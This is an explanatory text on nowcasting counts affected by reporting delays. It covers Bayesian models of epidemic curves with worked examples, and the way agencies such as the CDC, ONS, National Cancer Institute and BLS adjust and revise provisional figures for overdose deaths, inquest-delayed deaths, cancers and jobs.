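A health office in an outbreak may need a new estimate every morning, even with only a dozen new patients a day. Counts this small make the chain ladder's estimate for the latest day very unstable. If a tenth of cases are usually reported on the first evening, each report adds ten cases to the nowcast, and an evening without reports gives a nowcast of zero. Most epidemiological models stabilise the estimate by assuming that case numbers change gradually, which lets them use data from neighbouring days to estimate each day's cases.

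### Borrowing from neighbouring days

In the triangle, day 5's 45 reports alone give an estimated rate of 90, with a standard error of 13.4 (√45 / 0.5). Day 4's 80 reports give a rate of 100, with a standard error of 11.2. If admissions usually change by about 10 per cent from one day to the next, day 4 also gives a second estimate of 100 for day 5. Its standard error is 15 (√(11.2² + 10²)), which combines the error in day 4's rate with the possible change overnight.

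Weighting the two estimates by the inverse of their squared errors gives day 5 a rate of 94. Half of its reports are still missing, so the nowcast is 45 + 47 = 92. The nowcast's standard error is 8.5, compared with 9.5 using day 5's reports alone. Day 4 gets more weight when day 5 has fewer reports. If only a tenth of reports were due on the first evening and nine had arrived, day 5's own estimate would still be 90, but its standard error would be 30, and day 4 would get four fifths of the weight.

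This calculation assumes that admissions are as likely to fall as to rise from day 4 to day 5, which statisticians call a random walk. But admissions rose from an estimated 80 on day 3 to 100 on day 4. A model in which trends persist would predict another 25% rise, to 125. With the same weight as before, that prediction raises the rate to 106 and the nowcast to 98. If the earlier rise was chance, the model has extrapolated noise. A compromise is to let the trend fade, so that if half of it carries over on a logarithmic scale, the prediction is 112.

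A smooth curve therefore has the most influence on the latest days, where the fewest reports are available to contradict it.

### A model in three layers

Höhle and an der Heiden built a model of this kind for the 2011 German *E. coli* outbreak. It is hierarchical, meaning it has several layers, each with its own probability distribution.

The first layer is the epidemic curve, in which the logarithm of λ follows a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Here the pieces are quadratic, the bend can change about every six days, and the model penalises sharp changes. The researchers wanted a fairly smooth curve without a fixed shape. An epidemic that spreads from person to person tends to rise, level off and fall, but an outbreak from contaminated food depends on where the food goes and how long it keeps, and officials feared several waves. The researchers also did not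 let the bend change in roughly the last week, to limit extrapolation from a few recent reports.

The second layer is the delay distribution, which they described by **reporting hazards**. The reporting hazard at delay d is the probability that a report arrives after exactly d days, given that it has not arrived earlier. (The reverse-time hazard g(d) instead conditions on the report having arrived by day d.) If reports take 0, 1 or 2 days with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the hazard at delay 0 is 0.5. The hazard at delay 1 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because half of the reports have not yet arrived, and the hazard at delay 2 is 1, because no report takes longer than two days.

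Hazards make it easy to let delays depend on other variables. A variable can shift the odds of being reported on each day through a single number, and the delay probabilities still add up to 1. If a second clerk doubles the odds, the first hazard rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the second from 0.6 to 0.75, and the delay distribution becomes (0.67, 0.25, 0.08).

The variable can depend on the occurrence date or on the report date. A new clerk, a weekend or a public holiday affects everyone whose report is still waiting, so it depends on the report date. If the clerk started on day 5, day 4's patients had the old odds of being reported on their first evening and the new odds on their second. The share reported is then 0.875, so the nowcast for day 4 is 91 instead of 100. For day 5, the nowcast is 45 / 0.67 = 68, and a model that left out the clerk would give 90, which is a third too high.

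The first evening's reports alone cannot reveal such a change, because a low first count can mean a low share reported, a low total or both (Stoner and Economou 2019, *Multivariate hierarchical frameworks for modeling delayed reporting in count data*). Reports about earlier days help to separate the two. If day 4 had 100 admissions, 50 were still unreported when day 5 began. We would expect 30 of these to be reported on day 5 at the old speed and about 38 with the doubled odds. The actual number was 30, which fits the old speed. For this reason, Stoner and Economou prefer models that estimate the delays and the totals together.

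The third layer is the chance variation in the counts. Each cell of the triangle follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp, as before, or a negative binomial distribution if the counts vary more than Poisson counts would.

Höhle and an der Heiden fitted all three layers together using Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity. They drew thousands of plausible combinations of curve, delay distribution and missing counts. The totals from these draws form the nowcast's distribution, which therefore includes the uncertainty in the estimated delays.

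### The German outbreak of 2011

Contaminated sprouts caused the outbreak, which lasted from May to July. The researchers counted patients with the severe kidney complication by day of hospitalisation, because hospitalisation was a more reliable sign of the outbreak than the start of diarrhoea. The records held a hospitalisation date for 658 of these patients.

On 23 May, health authorities asked local and state offices to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and delays fell markedly. The hierarchical model included a change-point that shifts the reporting hazards from that date onwards. The shift applied by report date, so it also sped up reports about people who had entered hospital before 23 May.

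The test ran from 2 June, when the Robert Koch Institute (Germany's national public health institute) produced its first nowcast, to 4 July, when officials declared the outbreak over. On each of these 33 days, the researchers used only the reports then on file to nowcast the ten days from 3 to 12 days earlier, producing 330 nowcasts in all. They left out the latest three days because those counts depended mostly on chance. The maximum delay was 15 days.

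They compared each nowcast with the final count using the ranked probability score. For every possible count, this score takes the forecast probability that the final count is no higher, subtracts 1 if it was no higher and 0 if it was, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. Lower is better, and a forecast that gives one number with certainty scores its absolute error.

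| Method | Mean ranked probability score | Final count outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, with a change in delays on 23 May | 1.39 | 9% |
| Truncation corrected, delays constant | 1.77 | 5% |
| Truncation ignored, delays constant | 1.79 | 7% |
| Lawless's estimate with a normal approximation | 15.23 | 16% |
| Equal probability for every count up to 300 | 95.10 | 84% |

Lawless's method did badly because it represented the uncertainty around its estimates poorly. Its central estimates were typically off by 2.50 cases, against 2.51 for the second model. But it used a normal distribution, which doesn't suit counts in single figures, and when no reports had arrived for a day, it gave a nowcast of exactly zero with complete certainty. The second and third models avoided this by assuming that every day's rate came from the same gamma distribution, so their nowcasts allowed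 for cases on days without reports.

The uncorrected model came so close to the corrected one because its bias towards short delays resembled the real speed-up. The same can happen in the triangle. If the second clerk did start on day 5, the right nowcast for that day is 68. The corrected method gives 90 because it learned its delays mostly from the slower days. The raw column shares ignore truncation and gave 78, which is closer. Höhle and an der Heiden call the uncorrected model an "ad-hoc way" to compensate and still recommend the correction.

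The hierarchical model had two advantages, the change-point and the smooth curve. It also beat the other two Bayesian models in the researchers' simulation with constant delays, where the change-point had no speed-up to model. This suggests that the smooth curve was useful on its own.

But in the first days of June, when counts were highest, the hierarchical model was no better than the others, even though it was the only one that allowed for the speed-up. Its flexible delay model and quadratic trend together over-extrapolated. The model worked very well once the outbreak had passed its peak. The researchers suggest that stronger priors might have helped at the start, and they point out that a robust method is often more useful in an outbreak than the best-fitting one. A simpler remedy for changing delays, a moving window of 25 days, slightly improved all the Bayesian models.

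The hierarchical model's 95 per cent intervals missed the final count 9 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 5 per cent. The 330 nowcasts are not independent tests, because each day's final count appears up to ten times and all the counts come from one outbreak.

### Where the extra variation goes

Later models mostly differ in how they explain overdispersion. The extra variation can come from the epidemic or from the reporting, such as when a clerk enters a week's forms in one sitting. The source matters because only variation in the epidemic makes the final count more variable.

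The simplest models are regressions on the cells of the triangle. In a **generalised additive model** (GAM), the logarithm of each cell's mean is a sum of smooth curves, typically one for the date and one for the delay, with further terms that let delays change over time. Each cell's count varies independently around its mean, usually with a negative binomial distribution. Standard software can fit such a model quickly. Bastos and colleagues published a widely used Bayesian version in 2019.

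Suppose a day has an expected total of 100 events with delay probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the count at each delay is negative binomial with φ = 25. The counts have variances of 150, 66 and 36. If they are independent, the total has a variance of 252 and a standard deviation of 16. If the extra variation came from the epidemic, the total would be negative binomial with a standard deviation of 22, and the regression's intervals would be too narrow before any reports arrive. If it came from the reporting process, the total would still be Poisson with a standard deviation of 10, and the intervals would be too wide. The fitted regression has the same φ in both cases.

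Stoner and Economou model the total first and then its division between the delays. The total is negative binomial. The share reported at each delay varies randomly around its mean, following a generalised Dirichlet distribution (a flexible distribution for shares that add up to 1). In practice, the analyst handles one delay at a time, as with fixed hazards, but the hazard varies from day to day. Suppose half of 100 patients are expected to be reported on the first evening. A fixed hazard gives that count a standard deviation of 5. If the hazard varies with a concentration parameter of 20, the standard deviation is 12. A low count that evening is then weaker evidence of a low total, because reporting may just have been slow.

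They tested the method on dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro, treating a week in March 2013 as the present and counting reports that arrived within about six months. A regression on the cells gave almost the same central estimates, but with much wider intervals. With less than a fifth of the latest week's cases reported, one version of the new model gave a 95 per cent interval of about 1,300 to 3,500 cases. The extra variation in the shares was necessary, because without it fewer than 70 per cent of the observed shares fell inside their 95 per cent intervals.

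Another family of models keeps the independent cells but writes each mean as λ × p and builds the delay probabilities from hazards, as Höhle and an der Heiden did. *Model definition and implementation* describes one implementation, the R package epinowcast. By default, log λ follows a random walk, and the delays follow a log-normal distribution cut off at the maximum delay. The analyst can add separate effects for the occurrence date and the report date, so that being admitted on a Monday and being reported on a Monday can have different effects. epinowcast also handles records that lack an occurrence date, such as the 169 German patients without a hospitalisation date. The model assumes that these patients had the same delays as everyone else and uses their report dates to estimate how many were hospitalised each day.

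A simpler related method is NobBS ("nowcasting by Bayesian smoothing"), which McGough and colleagues published in 2020 and which takes only one line of code to run. It combines a random walk with a delay distribution that is fixed within the window of data, so the estimated delays change only as the window moves forward.

### Two series at once

Data from one series can improve the nowcast of a related one, just as data from neighbouring days can. Brazil counts hospital patients with severe acute respiratory illness and, among them, those who test positive for COVID-19. Halliday, Stoner and colleagues modelled the two series together in *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* (2026). Each series has its own generalised Dirichlet model of delays. The COVID-19 patients are modelled as a varying share of all the patients, so their nowcast can never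 exceed the total. The median delay from first symptoms to entry in the national database was 11 days, and the researchers set the maximum delay at 20 weeks.

They modeled the epidemic curve with a trend that persists at first and then levels off, like the fading trend in the triangle. They estimated from the data how quickly it fades in each state.

They compared the model with NobBS and with separate models for the two series, on 20 dates between December 2021 and August 2024 in all 27 federative units (the states and the federal district). The figures below are mean absolute errors for the current week, measured in patients, assuming that positive tests reach the database as early as possible.

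| Model | All severe respiratory illness | COVID-19 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 57.3 | 26.5 |
| Separate models | 63.8 | 25.0 |
| NobBS | 81.1 | 39.5 |

Most of the gain over NobBS came from the model for a single series, since the separate models achieved it without linking the series. Linking them reduced the error for the total by a further 10 per cent but slightly increased the error for COVID-19. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the COVID-19 counts to benefit most because testing adds extra steps. They suggest that these counts may have been too small to benefit from the link.

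The researchers had to assume when each positive test first appeared in the database, which does not record those dates, but the ranking was the same when they assumed longer delays. Another limitation is that two of them had developed one of the methods, and the team ran its competitor mostly at default settings. However, they fixed the test dates in advance and did not adjust their priors to improve the results. The gain over NobBS tended to be larger in places with more cases, where the signal is clearer.

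### Intervals from past errors

Tariq and colleagues packaged the reverse-time estimator with a moving window for the many health offices that have nobody who can build and check a hierarchical model. They demonstrated it on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed conflict disrupted reporting and delays were stable for only a few weeks at a time.

Johnson and colleagues based their R package, baselinenowcast, on the chain ladder and estimated its uncertainty intervals from the method's past errors. The calculation has five steps.

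1. **Estimate the delays.** The package uses the chain ladder, which for the triangle gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

2. **Fill the empty cells.** The usual estimate is the reports received divided by the share reported, R/F. The package uses (R + 1 − F)/F instead, which is the average total if every total was equally likely beforehand. For day 5 this gives 91 instead of 90, a negligible change. If no reports had arrived, it would give 1 instead of 0, and with only a tenth of reports due it would give 9. The empty cells are this total multiplied by the delay probabilities.

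3. **Repeat the nowcast for past dates.** The package removes the latest diagonal of the triangle, makes the nowcast again from what is left, and compares it with the reports that have since arrived. Then it removes another diagonal and repeats the comparison.

The next table shows this for the triangle, using every day on file at each date and leaving out the small correction for zeros.

| Nowcast made at the end of | Day of admission | Further reports predicted by day 5 | Further reports received by day 5 |
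|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 2 | 20.9 | 25 |
| Day 3 | 3 | 38.5 | 40 |
| Day 4 | 3 | 15.3 | 17 |
| Day 4 | 4 | 30.0 | 30 |

For each distance from the present, the package then fits a negative binomial distribution whose mean is the predicted number. Its parameter φ measures how widely the actual numbers scattered around the predictions. Day 4's last reports are still missing, but the package can use those that have arrived, because a random part of a negative binomial count is also negative binomial with the same φ.

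4. **Simulate the missing reports.** The package draws many possible numbers of missing reports from the fitted distribution, with the mean from step 2 and the φ from step 3.

5. **Add the reports already received.** The nowcast can then never fall below the number of reports on file, which for day 5 is 45.

The errors in the table are all smaller than the standard deviation of a Poisson count, so the fit would estimate little or no extra variation beyond Poisson. The package accepts as few as two dates, but a reliable estimate of φ needs far more. By default, the package uses data covering three times the maximum delay. With a maximum delay of 40 days, it estimates the delays from 60 days of data and the errors from 60 past nowcasts.

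The method doesn't model why past nowcasts were wrong. If weekends or a slow laboratory made them miss by 20 per cent, the intervals widen to match. But the fitted distribution is centred on the chain ladder estimate, so a consistent error widens the intervals without shifting them. For example, three of the four predictions in the table were too low and the fourth was exact, but the method would not raise the next nowcast to compensate. The intervals also don't account for disruptions unlike any reflected in the past errors.

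The package can estimate delays for each weekday separately or borrow them from a larger series, for example by using national delays for a small age group. It does not model delays that change over time. Its designers intended it partly as a baseline for complicated models, and in their tests on German and English data it improved on the uncorrected counts.

### What health agencies do with the estimates

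In 2011, the Robert Koch Institute sent nowcasts to its outbreak team every day. Officials needed to know whether the outbreak was continuing, whether control measures were working and how many hospital beds to prepare. According to Johnson and colleagues, Massachusetts and the Dutch public health institute now show nowcasts on public dashboards, and Britain's Health Security Agency uses them internally for norovirus, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. Brazil's InfoGripe system nowcasts severe respiratory illness using the method of Bastos and colleagues.

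Some agencies do not nowcast. In 2025, researchers sent New Zealand's health ministry 15 reports on respiratory disease. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reproduces the report of 1 August, in which the data ended on 27 July for COVID-19 and 19 July for influenza and RSV because of reporting delays. The 28-day forecasts started from those dates, so the first 13 days of the influenza forecast had already passed when the ministry received it.

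Agencies often want to know the direction of an epidemic as well as its size. The **reproduction number** (Rt) is the average number of people each infectious person infects at a given time. Infections grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Analysts estimate it as a ratio of new infections to earlier infections, with each earlier infection weighted by how infectious the infected person is likely to be now.

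Infections that nobody ever records have little effect on this ratio. If the records always include one infection in fifty, the fraction cancels, as CDC's *Rt* explains. Reporting delays lower the ratio because they leave the newest counts less complete than the earlier ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that the patients admitted on days 3 and 4 infected those admitted on day 5. The uncorrected counts give 45 / 80 = 0.56, which suggests a rapidly shrinking epidemic, while the nowcasts give 90 / 90 = 1.

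The CDC publishes such estimates for COVID-19, influenza and RSV from emergency department visits. The CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the GAM that the agency has used since 2026. The model first nowcasts recent visits and forecasts the next two weeks. Because today's infections lead to visits days later, it then shifts the series back by the average time from infection to visit and calculates the ratio.

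The model compares visits for each disease with visits for everything else, so that a hospital's failed data feed is not mistaken for a fall in illness. It also shares information between places, as the smooth curve does between days. The estimate for an area with few visits relies more on data from its neighbours, especially those with which it shares the most commuters. The agency's earlier software estimated each state separately and was hard to extend to smaller areas. In the 2024–25 season, the new model predicted visits a week ahead at least as well as the old one.

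The agency publishes the probability that Rt is above 1 as a category. Infections are "growing" above 90 per cent, "likely growing" from 75 to 90 per cent, and "not changing" from 25 to 75 per cent, with matching categories for decline. "Not changing" covers both a stable epidemic and one whose direction is unclear. Day 5 of the triangle would fall into this category, since the rough interval of 69 to 111 admissions gives a crude ratio between 0.77 and 1.23. On 26 August 2026, COVID-19 infections were growing or likely growing in 48 states and not changing in two, according to CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024).

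With New Mexico's health department, the agency checked estimates from its earlier software against later data. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* reports that the estimates showed increases in COVID-19 spread earlier than the surveillance data did. They also confirmed that falls in emergency visits were real and not caused by missing reports. Readers could not make that distinction from the uncorrected Swedish death counts, which always seemed to be falling.

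Shifting the whole series back by one average delay is an approximation, because some people go to hospital two days after infection and others after two weeks. *Estimating the effective reproduction number in real-time for a single timeseries*, a worked example for epinowcast, instead uses one model of German COVID-19 admissions to estimate Rt together with the delays from infection to hospital and from hospital to report. The Rt estimate therefore reflects uncertainty about the delays. The joint model is slower and more complicated, and it depends on further assumptions about the disease, such as how long people take to infect others.

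## Official statistics: provisional counts of deaths, cancers and jobs

A national statistical office's revisions are more visible than an outbreak team's, because newspapers quote its figures and governments answer for them. An outbreak team can replace its nowcast every morning, and few people outside the team will notice. The statistical office also has to decide whether to publish an estimate or only a count of the records it holds.

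### Overdose deaths in the United States

In the United States, the death certificate for a suspected overdose is often filed before the toxicology results are back, with the manner of death listed as "pending investigation". The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the CDC, then has a record of the death but cannot count it as an overdose until the state sends the cause.

Every month the NCHS publishes two counts of overdose deaths for the latest 12-month period. The reported count includes only the deaths already coded as overdoses, and the predicted count adds an estimate of the rest. CDC's *Method to Adjust Provisional Counts of Drug Overdose Deaths for Underreporting* sets out the calculation. The researchers had saved a copy of the death records every week, so they could compare what was on file six months after a period ended with the final count. They then fitted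 a regression for completeness, the reported count as a percentage of the final one:

completeness = 100.5 + month effect − 16.8 × percentage of death records pending

The month effect depends on the month in which the 12-month period ends. It is zero for January and −1.0 for July. If 0.3 per cent of records are pending in a period ending in July, completeness is 100.5 − 1.0 − 5.0 = 94.5 per cent. The predicted count is then the reported count divided by 0.945. In a state with 1 per cent pending, completeness is 82.7 per cent, and the NCHS raises the count by about a fifth.

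One percentage point of pending records has such a large effect because it is a percentage of deaths from all causes. About 2.7 million people died in the United States in 2016, so 1 per cent is 27,000 records. A 16.8 per cent shortfall in about 65,000 overdose deaths is about 11,000 deaths, which implies that roughly two in five pending records turn out to be overdoses.

The chain ladder would apply the same factor to every period of the same age. The NCHS can do better because it sees part of the backlog. In the triangle, this would be like an office that knows how many of day 5's admission forms are still unprocessed, and lowers its estimate of F(0) when that number is unusually high.

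Using 12-month totals also helps. Overdose counts were on average 83 per cent complete after six months, but the 12-month totals were 93 to 98 per cent complete because most of the deaths in them were older. Similarly, the triangle holds 87 per cent of the estimated admissions for all five days (425 of 490), but only half of day 5's. However, a 12-month total is slow to show a change in direction.

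### How far the predictions moved

To test the method, the researchers used the records as they stood in July 2017 to predict overdose deaths for the 12 months to January 2017. The reported count was 63,295 and the predicted count was 66,158. By April 2018 the reported count had risen to 65,392, so the adjustment had replaced a shortfall of 2,097 deaths with an excess of 766, or 1.2 per cent. If the number of missing deaths followed a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation would be only about 46, so almost all of the error came from the adjustment factors. Some of the excess may not be an error, because a few death certificates were still pending in April 2018.

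This was an easy test, because the researchers had fitted the regression to deaths from 2015 and 2016, and eleven of the twelve test months were in 2016. Results for single states were more mixed. In Utah, 615 deaths had been reported and the prediction was 764, but the later count was 640, though 0.9 per cent of the state's records were still pending. In Connecticut, the prediction was 935 and the later count was 985. Some states send no certificate until they know the cause, so they have few pending records however many deaths they have yet to report. The researchers decided against a separate factor for each state, because a one-off computer failure could distort it for years.

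The NCHS has since shortened the lag from six months to four. According to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*, national predictions made with the two lags differed by less than 0.2 per cent. In April 2026 the agency refitted the factors to the final data for 2024.

Each May the NCHS announces a figure for overdose deaths in the previous calendar year. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease Almost 27% in 2024* (2025) gave 80,391 deaths for 2024, and CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) raised that to 81,313. The estimate for 2023 rose and then fell to 107,966, the figure quoted in Becker's Behavioral Health's *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year*.

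| Year of death | Predicted in May 2024 | Predicted in May 2025 | Predicted in May 2026 | Final count of US residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 107,543 | 110,037 | 107,966 | 105,007 |
| 2024 | | 80,391 | 81,313 | 79,385 |
| 2025 | | | 69,973 | |

The final file for 2023 had closed before May 2025, so the drop of 2,071 over the following year probably came from the refitted factors rather than new certificates. The NCHS adjusts even its final data, because some certificates are still pending a cause of death when the file closes and may never receive one.

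The predictions are therefore higher than the final counts. The two also cover slightly different groups, because the dashboard includes 400 to 500 deaths a year of people who lived abroad. Partnership to End Addiction's *Drug overdose deaths continue decline in 2024* gives the final count for 2024 as 79,385. That count covers only residents, as does the rate in CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026).

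The revisions changed the size of the fall between 2023 and 2024 but not its direction. It was 26.9 per cent in the first announcement, but the predictions of May 2026 imply 24.7 per cent and the final counts 24.4 per cent.

The adjustment matters much more for single states than for the whole country. In January 2026 the NCHS published figures for the 12 months to August 2025. Filter's *Delayed CDC Data Show the Drop in Overdose Deaths Has Slowed* compares the reported and predicted counts for Massachusetts, where reported deaths fell 42 per cent in a year, from 1,904 to 1,096. Including the further 467 deaths that the agency predicted reduces the fall to 18 per cent. For the whole country, the reported count was 69,172 and the predicted count 72,836.

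CDC's *Provisional County-Level Drug Overdose Death Counts* gives only reported figures, not predictions, along with the percentage of deaths pending and a note if a county's data have usually been less than 90 per cent complete after six months. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, compared these counts for the years to March 2025 and March 2026. Deaths had fallen in 842 counties, risen in 430 and stayed the same in 352. Jennings explains that the CDC withholds counts from 1 to 9, which left out nearly half of all counties, but does not mention that the later year is less complete than the earlier one. A county with 40 deaths in each year, but one certificate still pending for the later year, would be counted as having fewer deaths. The true number of counties with rising deaths is therefore probably above 430, though most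 of the certificates had arrived by then.

For the country as a whole, the CDC predicted 67,798 deaths for the year to March 2026, a fall of 12.3 per cent.

### Deaths that wait for an inquest

In England and Wales a death should be registered within five days unless a coroner has to investigate it. Coroners investigate violent, sudden and unexplained deaths, which cannot be registered until the investigation is over. The Office for National Statistics' *Impact of registration delays on mortality statistics* gives a median delay of 7 days for all deaths registered in 2022, 26 days for those certified by a coroner and 225 days for drug-related deaths.

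The ONS learns of a death only when it is registered, so it has no equivalent of the American "pending" records. Its recent data are right-truncated in the same way as the triangle. It avoids this problem in its main figures by counting deaths by date of registration. These counts are available early, never need revision and cover every region in the same way.

But a count of registrations mixes deaths from several years. The ONS bulletin of November 2026 reports 5,519 drug-poisoning deaths registered in 2025. Of these, 37.3 per cent occurred in 2025, 51.7 per cent in 2024 and 10.9 per cent earlier. In 2001, 61.7 per cent of the deaths registered had occurred in the same year. For suicides, which also need an inquest, the median registration delay was 184 days in the third quarter of 2026, according to the ONS.

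The number of registrations also depends on how fast coroners work. The expected backlog is the number of deaths per day times the mean delay, so fewer deaths are registered in a year when delays grow. About 15 people a day die of drug poisoning in England and Wales, so if the mean delay grew by three days during a year, about 45 registrations would move to the next year. In 2025 registrations fell by 46, and the rate per million people fell for the first time since 2012. The median delay shortened that year, from 214 to 209 days in England and from 279 to 253 in Wales, which should have raised registrations if anything. That makes a real fall more likely, but these delays are grouped by report date, so they can also shorten because coroners closed fewer old cases.

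This uncertainty is larger for regions. In one year, the rate of registered deaths fell by 23.8 per cent in London and rose by 16.3 per cent in the South West. Registrations alone cannot show how much of these changes came from coroners clearing or building up a backlog.

The ONS also counts the deaths by the year in which they occurred, and these counts are affected by truncation. It publishes one version that includes every death registered by the end of 2025, and another that includes only deaths registered within 18 months of the end of the year in which they occurred.

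| Year of death | Registered by the end of 2025 | Registered within 18 months of the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,574 | 2,510 |
| 2019 | 4,807 | 4,549 |
| 2022 | 5,243 | 4,987 |
| 2023 | 5,289 | 5,170 |
| 2024 | 4,928 | 5,203 |

The 2024 figure is higher in the second version because the ONS added provisional registrations up to June 2026. In the first version, the rate per million people seems to fall by 7 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but with the fixed window it was 87.5 in both years.

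A fixed window compares years fairly only if the share of deaths registered within it stays the same, and that share has fallen. Of the 2010 deaths now on file, 2.5 per cent were registered after the window closed. For 2019 the figure is 5.4 per cent, even though those deaths have had nine fewer years to be registered. The fixed-window series therefore understates the growth in deaths between 2010 and 2019, showing 81 per cent when the growth in all deaths now on file is 87 per cent.

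It also understates the eventual count for the latest year. About 5 per cent of the deaths from 2019 to 2022 were registered after the window closed. If the same is true of 2024, the eventual count will be about 5,203 / 0.95 = 5,480.

The ONS doesn't publish an estimate of this kind, but it plans to use statistical methods that allow for late registrations. The change follows a consultation, described in ONS's *User engagement with suicide statistics* (2025), on whether to report by date of registration or date of death. England already has a faster source, which counts deaths that police suspect to be suicides without waiting for an inquest. *Near to real time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* warns against using it for absolute numbers. The monthly rates use between 58 and 87 per cent of the police records received.

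### Cancer registries

American cancer registries add to their counts for many years after a diagnosis. A melanoma that a dermatologist removes in a private office may take longer to reach the registry than a tumour treated in hospital. Registries also remove cases when a clerk finds that two records describe the same patient, or when a pathologist decides that a tumour was benign.

The National Cancer Institute waits about 22 months after the end of a year before it first counts that year's cancer cases. In November 2024, registries sent in the cases diagnosed in 2022, and the institute released them the following spring. Each later release updates the counts for all earlier years.

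Clegg, Feuer and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of reporting delay and reporting error on cancer incidence rates and trends*, studied nine registries in the institute's SEER programme. After the standard wait of about two years, the first counts included 88 to 97 per cent of the estimated final number of cases, depending on the cancer. Reaching 99 per cent would take 4 to 17 years. Melanoma incidence among white men seemed to have fallen by about 4 per cent a year since 1996 in the uncorrected data, but the corrected data showed it rising by about 4 per cent a year since 1981.

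The Poisson model of the triangle cannot represent removals, because a cell that counts new reports cannot be negative. Suppose the first release for one cancer has 94 cases, 2 of them mistakes, and later releases add 8 cases and remove the 2, leaving 100. The correct factor for scaling the first release to the final count is 100/94, or 1.064. Counting only the additions would give 102/94, which is 2 per cent too high. Using only the net changes would give the right average, but an analyst could not fit a Poisson distribution in a year when more cases were removed than added.

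Midthune, Fay and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling reporting delays and reporting corrections in cancer registry data*, therefore modelled the corrections explicitly. What counts as a correction depends on how the analyst divides the data. If a registry reclassifies a patient's melanoma as another skin cancer, the case moves from one series to another, but the total for all cancers stays the same. The factors for separate cancers so need not add up to the factor for all cancers combined.

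They also give each reporting year its own random effect. If a registry hires more staff and clears a backlog, that year's submission has extra cases for many diagnosis years at once. A whole diagonal of the triangle is then too high, which is the problem Mack warned insurers about.

The institute now publishes observed and delay-adjusted rates side by side. For all cancers together, the adjustment to the latest year is only a few per cent because the institute has already waited so long. It still matters, because year-to-year changes in cancer rates are often smaller than that.

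### Payroll jobs

Employment figures are also provisional, but for different reasons. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies each month how many people are on their payrolls. It publishes a first estimate early the next month and revises it twice as more answers come in.

The first estimate of jobs includes a guess for firms that have not yet replied. In a sample of ten firms that had 100 employees each last month, six might reply on time and report 606 employees between them, a rise of 1 per cent. The statistician assumes that the other four grew at the same rate and publishes 1,010. If those four then report 396 employees, the revised total is 1,002, and if they report 410, it is 1,016. Late replies can therefore move the estimate in either direction, whereas the day 5 count of 45 admissions can only go up unless the office withdraws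 a report.

The BLS also revises job figures for reasons other than late answers. Employers hire and lay off people at predictable times of the year, and the BLS removes this pattern by seasonal adjustment. Each new month of data slightly changes the estimated pattern, and therefore the adjusted figures for earlier months. The sample also misses firms that have just opened, so the BLS estimates their jobs with a model.

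Once a year the BLS corrects its estimated level of employment to match a nearly complete count, which comes mainly from unemployment insurance tax records. It announces a preliminary figure for this **benchmark revision** in late summer and the final one early the next year.

| Employment in | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | +462,000 | +506,000 |
| March 2023 | −306,000 | −187,000 |
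| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |

These are small fractions of a total of about 159 million jobs; the last is 0.5 per cent. But the headline figure is the monthly change in the total, which is often below 200,000, so a tiny error in the level can cancel it out. A delay distribution does not help with errors like these. An analyst could base an interval for the final figure on the size of past revisions, as Johnson and colleagues did for nowcasts, but would need a distribution that allows both upward and downward revisions.

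On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

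The revisions were unusually large, but both were smaller than the margin of error the BLS had published, a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 136,000 jobs on either side of a monthly change. Large upward revisions had also occurred. The estimate for August 2021 rose from 235,000 to 483,000 in two months. News reports usually give the first figure without the interval, so a reader who took 147,000 as a count of jobs had some reason to find the revised figure of 14,000 suspicious.

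### Raw counts, withheld periods and adjusted estimates

The simplest policy is to publish the count of records received so far, with a warning that it is incomplete. Anyone can check the count against the files, and the office does not need a model. A county with a dozen overdose deaths a year may have no good alternative, because its own delays are too irregular to estimate and the state's correction factor may not fit.

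Readers tend to skip warnings about provisional figures, as the Swedish death counts showed, and during the pandemic some governments applied legal thresholds to uncorrected ones. A warning also has to be specific to be useful. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS highlights late death registrations problem to stats watchdog* reproduces a warning that the missing share probably differs by age and cause of death. This alerts readers to a bias in comparisons between groups as well as in the total.

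An office that withholds figures for recent periods publishes fewer wrong ones, and its users don't need to understand reporting delays. Every agency here does this to some extent. The NCHS waits four months and the National Cancer Institute almost two years. The ONS published its fixed-window count for 2024 in November 2026. Waiting does little harm when a figure is used for research into long trends, but it does serious harm when a new drug is killing people. It also never removes the whole gap, as the late cancer cases and inquests show.

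Adjusted estimates give the fairest view of the recent trend if reporting delays follow their past pattern. But the office then has to defend a figure that is not a count of records it holds, and revise it when the model changes, as happened with the 2023 overdose figure. The NCHS also publishes its predictions without prediction intervals, so readers cannot tell that the estimate for Utah is much less certain than the national one. The NCHS and the cancer institute both publish the reported count next to the prediction, which at least lets readers see how much of the figure is estimated.

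Agencies mostly check their adjustments against later, more complete data. The NCHS compares old predictions with later counts and refits its factors when a new year of final data is ready. The BLS has the strongest check, because its benchmark comes from a separate and nearly complete source. The ONS can test its planned estimates on data from past years, because each registration includes both the date of death and the date of registration.

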